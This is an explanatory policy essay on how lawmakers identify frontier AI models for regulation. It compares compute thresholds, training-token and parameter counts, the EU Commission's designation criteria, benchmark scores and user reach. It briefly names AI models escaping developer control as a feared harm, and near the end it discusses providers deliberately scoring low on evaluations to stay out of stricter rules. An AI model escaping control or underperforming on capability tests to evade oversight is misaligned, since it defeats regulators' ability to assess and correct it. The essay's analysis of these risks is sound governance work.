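# Alternatives to compute thresholds for designating AI models: expert panels, training-data size and ministerial powers

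## What it means to designate an AI model, and what a compute cutoff misses

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Most models pose little danger to the public. A small number are so general and capable that governments worry they could cause large-scale harm, such as by helping with a biological weapon, automating a cyberattack or escaping their developer's control. The European Union and three American states have put special duties on the companies that build these models, and each first had to decide how to identify them.

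A legislature can write a compute threshold into the statute, a rule that covers every model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations (the cutoff). Or it can provide for designation, an official decision that a particular model or provider falls under stricter rules. Designation requires someone to assess the individual model or provider, which a compute threshold does not, so the outcome depends on who makes the assessment, what evidence they use and who can overrule them.

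Lawmakers could avoid the choice by regulating every model alike, but few want to. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-review article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, argues that a law against extreme harm has to identify the models that warrant attention, and that a narrow target spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, warns that officials who must scrutinise too many models will be overwhelmed, while too light a regime leaves the risks unaddressed.

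### What follows for the developer

In the EU, the strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the AI Act requires a provider of such a model with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against intrusion. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting market access and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

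The American state laws are lighter and rely mainly on disclosure. Under the California act, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), any developer of a "frontier model" must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

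New York and Illinois copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. For a covered model, a large developer must therefore maintain a programme of tests, reports and outside inspection that an uncovered model would not require.

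### Parameters, tokens and operations

All four laws use the same measure, training compute, which is the total amount of arithmetic done to train a model. A model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Language models are trained on tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Each token processed during training requires a round of arithmetic, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

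A rule of thumb gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Twice the text would bring it to 1.2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres when they wrote, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations.

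The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, so doubling the text in the example would put the model in the strict class. California, New York and Illinois set their cutoffs at 10^26 FLOP. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to that state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

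The American number is older than any of these laws. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's cutoff matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It is unclear why the EU and the Americans chose different figures. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 critique by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, notes that neither side elaborated on its reasons.

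### The case for the cutoff

Compute is an easily measured proxy for capability, which is hard to measure. The European Union wants to regulate general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in the words of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), but capability has no agreed unit. Compute is a plausible substitute because of empirical regularities known as scaling laws. As developers use more computation in training, a model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve, and models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks.

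Heim and Koessler also defend compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can calculate the compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and has to estimate it anyway because a leading model can tie up tens of thousands of chips. There is little to dispute afterwards, because the company that rents out the chips can confirm the usage without seeing the code or the data. Compute also tracks cost. They put the rented computing for a 10^25 run at about $7 million and for a 10^26 run at about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments, so a student project will not cross the threshold by accident. But they cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed cutoff reaches smaller firms over time.

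Heim and Koessler propose the compute threshold as an initial filter, not a measure of danger. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Under their proposal, crossing the threshold should alert the regulator and oblige the developer to test the model, and the test results should decide which safeguards it needs. Pistillo and colleagues also see the threshold as an initial filter, and add that any cutoff needs a mechanism for updating it. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly identifies very large online platforms by a count of 45 million monthly users and only then requires them to study their risks.

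Even determined critics of compute thresholds want some kind of threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to FLOP as the metric, but they also reject a multi-part qualitative test because it would leave developers too unsure of their position.

A compute cutoff used as a filter handles harmless models that land above the line much better than dangerous models that land below it. The developer of a harmless model pays for some tests and paperwork, and a regulator can then relax the remaining requirements, but nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below the line. *The Closing Window* (2026) explicitly states that the filter works only while the models developers can train below the line are not dangerous. Most arguments against the cutoff give reasons to doubt that this condition will continue to hold.

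### What the count misses

Efficiency is the most familiar of these reasons. Every year, better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the most widely discussed structural threat to the whole approach. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite "mixture of experts" designs, which send each input through only part of the model, and Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. By the rule of thumb, the same saving in tokens would bring a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run below the EU's line if the model stayed the same size.

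Heim and Koessler expected the drift to be gradual, which would give regulators time to update the threshold, but updating it has proved harder than they hoped. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 figure. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass it. In July 2024, Cohere had made the opposite complaint, that existing models were unlikely to reach the cutoffs at all. As a cutoff ages, growing budgets push unremarkable models over it, while better methods let capable ones stay under. Raising the cutoff helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

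A general compute cutoff can also miss narrow models. A model trained only on biological sequences may take little compute and still help somebody design a pathogen. US rules have accounted for this since the revoked 2023 order, which set a cutoff of 10^23 operations for such models, a thousand times lower than its general one. The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI uses 10^24 for them and 10^25 for other models. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he argued in part that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so.

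Current state laws apply only to models with broad training data and general uses, so they don't cover a pure biology model of any size. California's legislature acknowledged in its act that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation might follow. Heim and Koessler argue that narrow models belong under other laws, which is reasonable but depends on those laws existing.

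Distillation is more awkward because it breaks the link between a model's abilities and the compute used to train it. A developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a small model with similar abilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the effect as a decoupling of what a model can do in use from the original training run. The first version of New York's act, in the text the New York State Senate published, covered models distilled from a covered model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the clause applied once the computing for the small model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments repealed that version, and no state law now covers distillation. New York's new text, California's act and the engrossed Illinois bill all lack a distillation clause.

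Reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the compute it adds would suggest. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, and developers use it after the main run to improve reasoning. All three states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Heim and Koessler reported, however, that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute used. Suppose a model has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 1% brings it to 5.05 × 10^25, about half the American cutoff, but at the lower of their two figures it may now perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10^26. These figures are from 2024 and predate much of today's practice, but later work agrees with them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* finds that teaching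 a model to reason at length can take extremely little extra training compute for the gain it brings.

That extra training takes effect when somebody runs the model, but the compute count excludes inference, the computation a model spends on answering. A user can have the model reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or work within a program that gives it tools and a memory. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that, because of such methods, training compute no longer determines capability for the most advanced models. On this account, a task that requires 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough computation at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its existence is hard to deny. No regime in Ansari's comparison, which includes the EU's, attaches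 any duty to inference.

This objection is the hardest to meet by redrafting the law. A legislature can respond to others by lowering the cutoff, adding a second one for biology or restoring a clause on distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference compute as well, but the amount depends on customers and is unknown when training begins, so a law that counted it would lose the early certainty that made compute attractive as a measure. Ansari still keeps the training cutoff as a first screen, roughly the role Heim and Koessler gave it in 2024, although such a screen can now be expected to let more models through.

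A fixed public number also gives some developers a reason to plan around it.

### Three tests and two questions

Anything that replaces or supplements the compute cutoff has to improve on it in some respects without being too much worse in others. Three tests show this trade-off.

- **Flexibility** is the ability of a method to reach a dangerous model its drafters did not foresee, and to release a harmless one.
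- **Predictability** is the ability of a developer to know in advance whether its model will be covered. California wrote a version of this into its act: officials who review the definitions must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.
- **Legitimacy** concerns the decider: whether it has legal authority, gives reasons and can be challenged.

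A compute threshold is very predictable but inflexible. Its legitimacy is mixed, since an elected legislature sets the number and officials have little room for favouritism, but the public has seen few reasons for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. The tests also conflict, because any power to change the rule quickly will unsettle someone who relied on it. Bertuzzi describes the EU's dispute over its ageing cutoff as a question of how adaptability "meshes with legal predictability".

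Arguments about alternatives to compute thresholds often confuse the question of what the law measures with the question of who decides. A legislature could put a test of dangerous capabilities in a statute and leave officials no discretion, while a minister with complete discretion could still choose to count FLOP. Replacing compute with a better measure may improve flexibility without improving legitimacy, and giving the decision to experts will not help much if their only evidence is the size of the training run.

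## Training-data size and parameter counts as substitutes for compute

The closest alternatives to a compute threshold are thresholds for parameter count or training-data size. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a legislature could set a cutoff for either number alone. Both are easier to explain to a parliament than floating-point operations, and both have already been used in legal texts on AI.

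### Where the law has used them

When EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, they came close to defining the most strictly regulated class of models by training data. The Council of the EU's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), described stricter rules for "high impact" foundation models (then a common name for general-purpose models). These were models "trained with large amount of data" whose complexity, capabilities and performance were "well above the average". The press release gave no number of tokens and no way to calculate the average, so developers could not have applied the definition to their own models. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* noted at the time that the criteria were not yet clear.

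The final Act kept the phrase "high-impact capabilities" but dropped data from the definition. Recital 111, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Data moved to Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model by decision. The first criterion is the number of parameters and the second is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", according to the text on Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* page.

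The Act also uses a parameter count to help distinguish general-purpose models from others. *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters* reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble under which models should count as general-purpose if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels.

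The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced the parameter count with compute to turn this passage into a test that developers could apply. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The Commission preferred compute because one number could replace separate thresholds for size and data.

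Eight worked examples in the guidelines show how much the choice of measure matters. The largest model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, but it used the least compute of the eight, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The smallest has 600 million parameters, too few to meet the recital's parameter count, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and exceeds the compute threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

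In the United States, President Biden's order of October 2023 also mentioned parameters. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes the order's main definition, under which a model had to be trained on broad data, have "at least tens of billions of parameters" and perform highly at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The reporting duties, however, relied on a placeholder definition until the Commerce Department could write its own, and for general models that placeholder used only the 10^26 compute cutoff.

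None of these texts let a token count or a parameter count alone put a model in the strictest class.

### The case for counting data

Governments regulate general-purpose models separately because the models can do so many things, and broad training data is part of the reason. Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97* page, describes such models as typically trained on large amounts of data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training corpus for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that covers 119 languages and includes books, code, science and reasoning problems. If a model's breadth makes its uses hard to foresee, a law could reasonably measure the training data that contributes to that breadth.

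Tokens are also easy to count. A developer converts its text into tokens to train on it, and can total them before the run starts. A compute estimate, by contrast, depends on assumptions about the chips and how fully the developer used them, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Some developers publish their token totals, so outsiders can look them up without asking for confidential information. A token cutoff might therefore be slightly more predictable than a compute threshold.

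The volume of training data is weaker evidence of generality than its breadth, because a developer can train a narrow model on an enormous amount of one kind of data. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative figure, but can only transcribe speech. The Commission would not treat it as general-purpose, and a large token count would be no better evidence of generality than a large amount of compute.

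### Token and parameter cutoffs applied to real models

The Qwen3 family is a good test of a token cutoff because all its models trained on about the same 36 trillion tokens. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters. The largest has 235 billion but is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 22 billion of them on each token. Only these active parameters add to the arithmetic, so the rule of thumb gives:

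Qwen3-0.6B: 6 × (0.6 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Qwen3-235B: 6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger model took about 37 times as much computation, but a token cutoff would treat the two alike despite their very different abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the small model 52.8% and the large one 87.8%, both measured before the final stages of training. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the small model scored 26.8%, barely better than guessing, and the large one scored 47.5%.

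Developers still normally train a whole family of models on one corpus. *K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report on a family of open models, describes four that differ in size by nearly a factor of ten and were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, is a problem for both measures. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The table below compares it with three Qwen3 models. The last column shows the result of wrongly using the total parameter count in the formula.

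| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compute if all parameters were active (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
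| Kimi K2 | 1,040 billion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |

Kimi K2 has more than four times as many total parameters as the largest Qwen3 model, but it took less computation to train. Estimating its training compute from total parameters would put it at almost ten times the EU's 10^25 cutoff, although the main training run took less than a third of the cutoff. The Commission's guidelines offer the formula with total parameters only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A law that counted total parameters would overstate the training compute of every mixture-of-experts model, as the last column does.

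A token cutoff could also exclude a capable model such as Kimi K2, which in July 2025 ranked first among open models, and fifth overall, on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Any token cutoff low enough to include Kimi K2 would also include Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters.

Counting only active parameters would be better, but it understates what a mixture-of-experts model can do, because parameters that are idle for one token store information the model can use on another. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team held the number of active parameters constant and added more "experts", the blocks from which the model selects a few for each token. Prediction error fell each time. A design that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach a given error as a design that used one in 48. Similarly, Qwen3-235B took less computation than Qwen3-32B but scored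 higher on 13 of the 15 tests in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

In the Kimi Team's experiment, using six times as many experts reduced compute by less than half. Total parameters therefore provide some information that compute does not, but much less than the raw number suggests.

The American order did not specify whether "tens of billions" referred to total or active parameters, although the word "contains" suggests the total. Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, would meet the size criterion only if the order meant total parameters. The criterion also became outdated quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 104 billion active, according to a note in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

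Two generations of Qwen models show why parameter count multiplied by training tokens works better than either number alone. The Qwen Team doubled its training data from about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 to about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Qwen3-32B has less than half the parameters of Qwen2.5-72B, but it did better on 10 of 15 tests. A cutoff at 50 billion parameters would cover only the older model, and a cutoff at 20 trillion tokens would cover only the newer one, although their training compute is nearly equal, at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-32B and 7.8 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B. Better data may explain part of the newer model's lead, but the result matches what the scaling laws would predict.

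A developer could also evade a cutoff on data size or parameter count alone fairly easily, since halving the training tokens and doubling the active parameters leaves compute unchanged. This may reduce performance somewhat, but a company close to the cutoff might accept that to avoid an annual audit. *Legal Considerations* gives resistance to manipulation as one reason many people prefer compute to the other two measures.

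### What a token count leaves out

The most serious omission in a token count is data quality, since a trillion tokens of textbooks count the same as a trillion tokens of spam. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for its predecessor. The newer model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests, which its developers credit to better data processing. They did not isolate the effect of data processing, and two generations of a model usually differ in other ways, so the report is suggestive evidence at most.

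In a more controlled test, the Kimi Team trained an early version of Kimi K2 on the same encyclopedia text in three ways, then asked it short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% correct answers. Rewriting the text once with another model and making ten passes over the new version gave 27.4%. Ten different rewritings, each read once, gave 28.9%. Each method amounted to about ten readings of the material, so the number of tokens processed should have been roughly the same. The gain of about five points therefore came from the form of the text, not from new facts. This was one test on one kind of knowledge, and the *Kimi K2* report treats synthetic data at larger scale as an open research question.

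The experiment also shows that the word "size" is ambiguous. Ten rewritings are ten times as much data as the original even if a rule counts only distinct text, whereas ten passes over the original are ten times as much only if the rule counts every token processed. One of the models in the European Commission's guidelines made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion. The Commission uses the larger number because each pass requires computation. Annex XIII refers to the size of "the data set", which on a natural reading is the smaller number.

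Token length varies between developers. Each uses its own vocabulary of word pieces (Qwen's has 151,669 entries), and a vocabulary with longer pieces splits the same book into fewer tokens. A token cutoff would need a standard way of dividing text, which none of the legal texts provides.

Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, is a growing share of training data. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training data. Synthetic data weakens the link between the volume of a corpus and its breadth, because a developer can enlarge a corpus almost without limit by rewriting what is already in it.

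A token count would also leave out the computation used to generate synthetic text. When the Commission assesses a model against the 10^25 cutoff, it expects the provider to count the computation used to generate any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider threw away. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, whereas a token count would include only the 10. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model, for example, would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter for each token. That is about 15% of the computation for training Qwen3-235B and more than five times the computation for training Qwen3-0.6B.

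Industry has resisted this rule. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that companies cannot isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic part of a corpus. If so, compute totals become less exact as companies use more synthetic data, and the compute threshold loses some of its advantage.

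Compute measures training on text, sound and pictures in a single unit, which a token count cannot do. The number of tokens in an image or video depends on how finely the developer cuts it into patches. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) reports that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, trained on about 15 trillion mixed text and visual tokens. That is close to Kimi K2's total, but a model may not learn as much, or the same things, from visual tokens as from the same number of text tokens. Some image generators do not learn from a stream of tokens at all. The Commission estimated the compute for one of these at about 10^23 FLOP, based on 200,000 hours of chip time.

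Reinforcement learning is perhaps the clearest case, since it needs little new text. For the reasoning stage of Qwen3, the Qwen Team collected 3,995 problems with checkable answers. After 170 training steps, the largest model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. At a generous estimate of 1,000 tokens per problem, the whole set would total 4 million tokens, about a ten-millionth of the original corpus. A compute count also understates the effect of this kind of training, but it does include the computation used to learn from the model's own attempts, which can be far longer than the problems.

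These omissions would make a token cutoff hard to keep up to date. Newer models do not always train on more text, although token totals have grown over the years along with compute budgets, and the Qwen Team doubled its own in one generation. The A.X K2 and K2-Horizon models used far fewer tokens than the 36 trillion of Qwen3, which dates from May 2025. The *Kimi K2* report explains that developers now try to get more from each token because good human writing is increasingly scarce. A cutoff of 30 trillion tokens, written in 2025 with the Qwen3 flagship in mind, would have missed both later families.

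### Who could check the number

A regulator that doubts a compute figure can ask the company that rented out the chips, while normally only the developer has a record of the training tokens. The regulator could estimate the token count by dividing the compute by six times the number of active parameters, which gives about 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2. But this calculation requires the compute figure, so a regulator able to do it would not need a token cutoff. The result also includes repeated tokens, so it cannot distinguish a large dataset from a small one used many times.

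Parameter counts are easier to check when a developer releases the model's weights, because anyone can download the files and count the parameters. But *K2-Horizon* observes that developers who publish their weights rarely publish the training data. Its own models, which its developers call "fully open", are an exception, so outsiders should be able to recount the tokens. For Qwen3 and Kimi K2, the public has to rely on the token counts the companies report.

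Developers of closed models usually disclose less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed data acquisition among the areas where the public lacks information. It recommends outside evaluators and whistleblower protections. An employee who knows what went into a corpus may be the person most likely to reveal that a published figure is wrong.

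In the EU, the Commission is best placed to check training-data size and parameter counts. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, even though the documents would help to determine whether they do. The guidelines give two methods for estimating compute but none for measuring a data set, so an official who received a token figure would first have to find out how the provider had counted.

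### Data as one factor among several

Most of these objections apply to a fixed cutoff. Supporters of data measures can reply that officials should consider data alongside other evidence, as Annex XIII requires. *Legal Considerations* argues more modestly that compute is the best of the three technical measures, but that the other two can still be useful as backups even though they are partly redundant. For example, if a provider's parameter count and token total imply far more compute than it has declared, officials have a reason to investigate.

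The industry submission takes the opposite view, calling data "far less reliable" than compute as a proxy for capability. It argues that quality drives performance more than volume does, and it finds larger gaps in the methods for measuring data than in those for measuring compute. The submission comes from an industry with interests to protect, and it also asks the Commission to raise the systemic-risk cutoff to 10^26 FLOP. However, the Qwen3 and Kimi K2 figures support its view of data.

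Data size also adds limited information because it overlaps with compute. For a dense model, parameters and tokens together determine most of the compute, so an assessment that considers all three may count the same fact three times. Parameter count adds somewhat more for mixture-of-experts models, which leave some parameters idle, and the quality and type of the data may matter a great deal. Type is easier to use than quality because officials can tell whether a model was trained on biological sequences, and the 2023 American order set a lower cutoff for models that were. Quality has no accepted unit, and the only measurement Annex XIII gives as an example, tokens, measures size.

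The size criteria might do little to determine whether a model like A.X K2 should be designated. Its parameter count of 688 billion seems large, but it trained on only 8.5 trillion tokens, a small dataset beside Qwen3's. With 33 billion parameters active, its training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the EU's cutoff. An official would have to look at its performance to know whether it matched the most advanced models.

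## The European Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can place a general-purpose model in the Act's strictest class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", even if the model's training compute falls below the cutoff. The Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the current text.

### Two ways into the strict class

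Under Article 51, a model belongs to the strict class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The duties apply as soon as a model fits the description, without an official decision. A provider whose model falls below the cutoff but performs as well as the leading ones has the same duties. It would have to work this out for itself, since Article 51 mentions "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" without naming a test.

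The Commission can also add a model to the class by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. To do so, it must decide that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The word "impact" makes designation broader than the presumption, since a model might affect the European market through its many users without being among the most capable. Before deciding, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

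### What the seven criteria measure

Parameter count and the quality or size of the data set come first in the annex, and both are weak evidence on their own.

Training compute, the third criterion, still matters below the cutoff, since a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is a more likely candidate than one trained with 10^23. The annex, as reproduced on Holistic AI's page, also allows estimates of the cost, duration or energy use of training. These help when a provider has kept poor records, but they are rough. Developers typically achieve between 20% and 60% of a chip's rated speed during training, so an official who knew only the number of chips and the running time could misjudge the compute by a factor of three.

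The fourth criterion concerns modalities, the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. An official can establish these by reading the documentation and trying the model. This is the only criterion that indicates a particular kind of danger, since a model that writes DNA sequences raises concerns that a model that writes poems does not. The annex refers to "state of the art thresholds" for each modality but does not provide any. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it probably could not designate a model that handles only biological sequences, however dangerous that model was.

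The fifth criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, as well as how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. Of the criteria, this one gives the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but it is also the hardest to standardise.

The last two criteria concern the model's reach, meaning how widely it has spread through the European market. The sixth is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

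### Turning benchmarks into a score

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. A pool of 15 experts worked with the Commission's AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies informed the Commission's 2025 guidelines, but they give the experts' opinions and do not bind the Commission.

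Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried to reduce capability to one number. They ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, with ten options per question), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. With each test score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the result was:

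score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator would then choose a reference model at the edge of the "most advanced" group and use its score as the cutoff. The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example.

This line divides the models quite differently from the compute cutoff. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored only 0.52, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, well above the line. DeepSeek-V3's developer reports that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's cutoff. The compute presumption would therefore have applied to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on this measure.

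Some of the scores look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, implausibly scored 73% on the mathematics test, against 48% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures, and say a real version would have to be far more rigorous. However, dropping any one of the four tests left the order of the models mostly unchanged.

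The proposal also recommends tests of longer, more independent work, such as fixing faults in real software, but the trial did not include them. The four tests it used provide little evidence about the autonomy and tool use that Annex XIII mentions.

To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only models that also reached minimum scores in science and mathematics would take the expensive tests. They recommend revising the tests and the cutoff every six months, and replacing a test once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum.

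A provider could also deliberately score low to stay out of the strict class. The proposal relies partly on the fact that a low score makes a product look bad to customers, and partly on a rule that the regulator's result should prevail if officials get much better performance using the same method. The second safeguard seems stronger, because a provider could show customers one set of results and the regulator another.

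### Counting users

The annex's figure of 10,000 business users counts registered businesses to which the provider has made the model available, whether or not they use it. A sole trader counts as much as a bank with 50,000 employees. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same number in its test for "gatekeeper" platforms, but also requires 45 million monthly end-users.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting people instead. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes somebody who merely reads an article it wrote. Every company that offers the model to many users would report three monthly figures:

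- registered users who sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
- unique internet addresses that did so without registering;
- users who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software call the model.

The Commission would add up the users reported for each model. Anyone who used a model through two companies would count twice, but according to the study, the overall effect should be negligible.

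API figures alone would be misleading, because one API customer may run an app with a million users. The proposal would therefore have the app's operator report as well. This would also cover open-weight models, whose developers may not know how many people use them because anyone can download and host them. Download counts and surveys are poor substitutes, because a download does not show how many people use the model afterwards, and most chatbot users could not say which version of which model they were using.

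Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. That is far more than 10,000 registered businesses, although the two figures count different things. Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand monthly reports.

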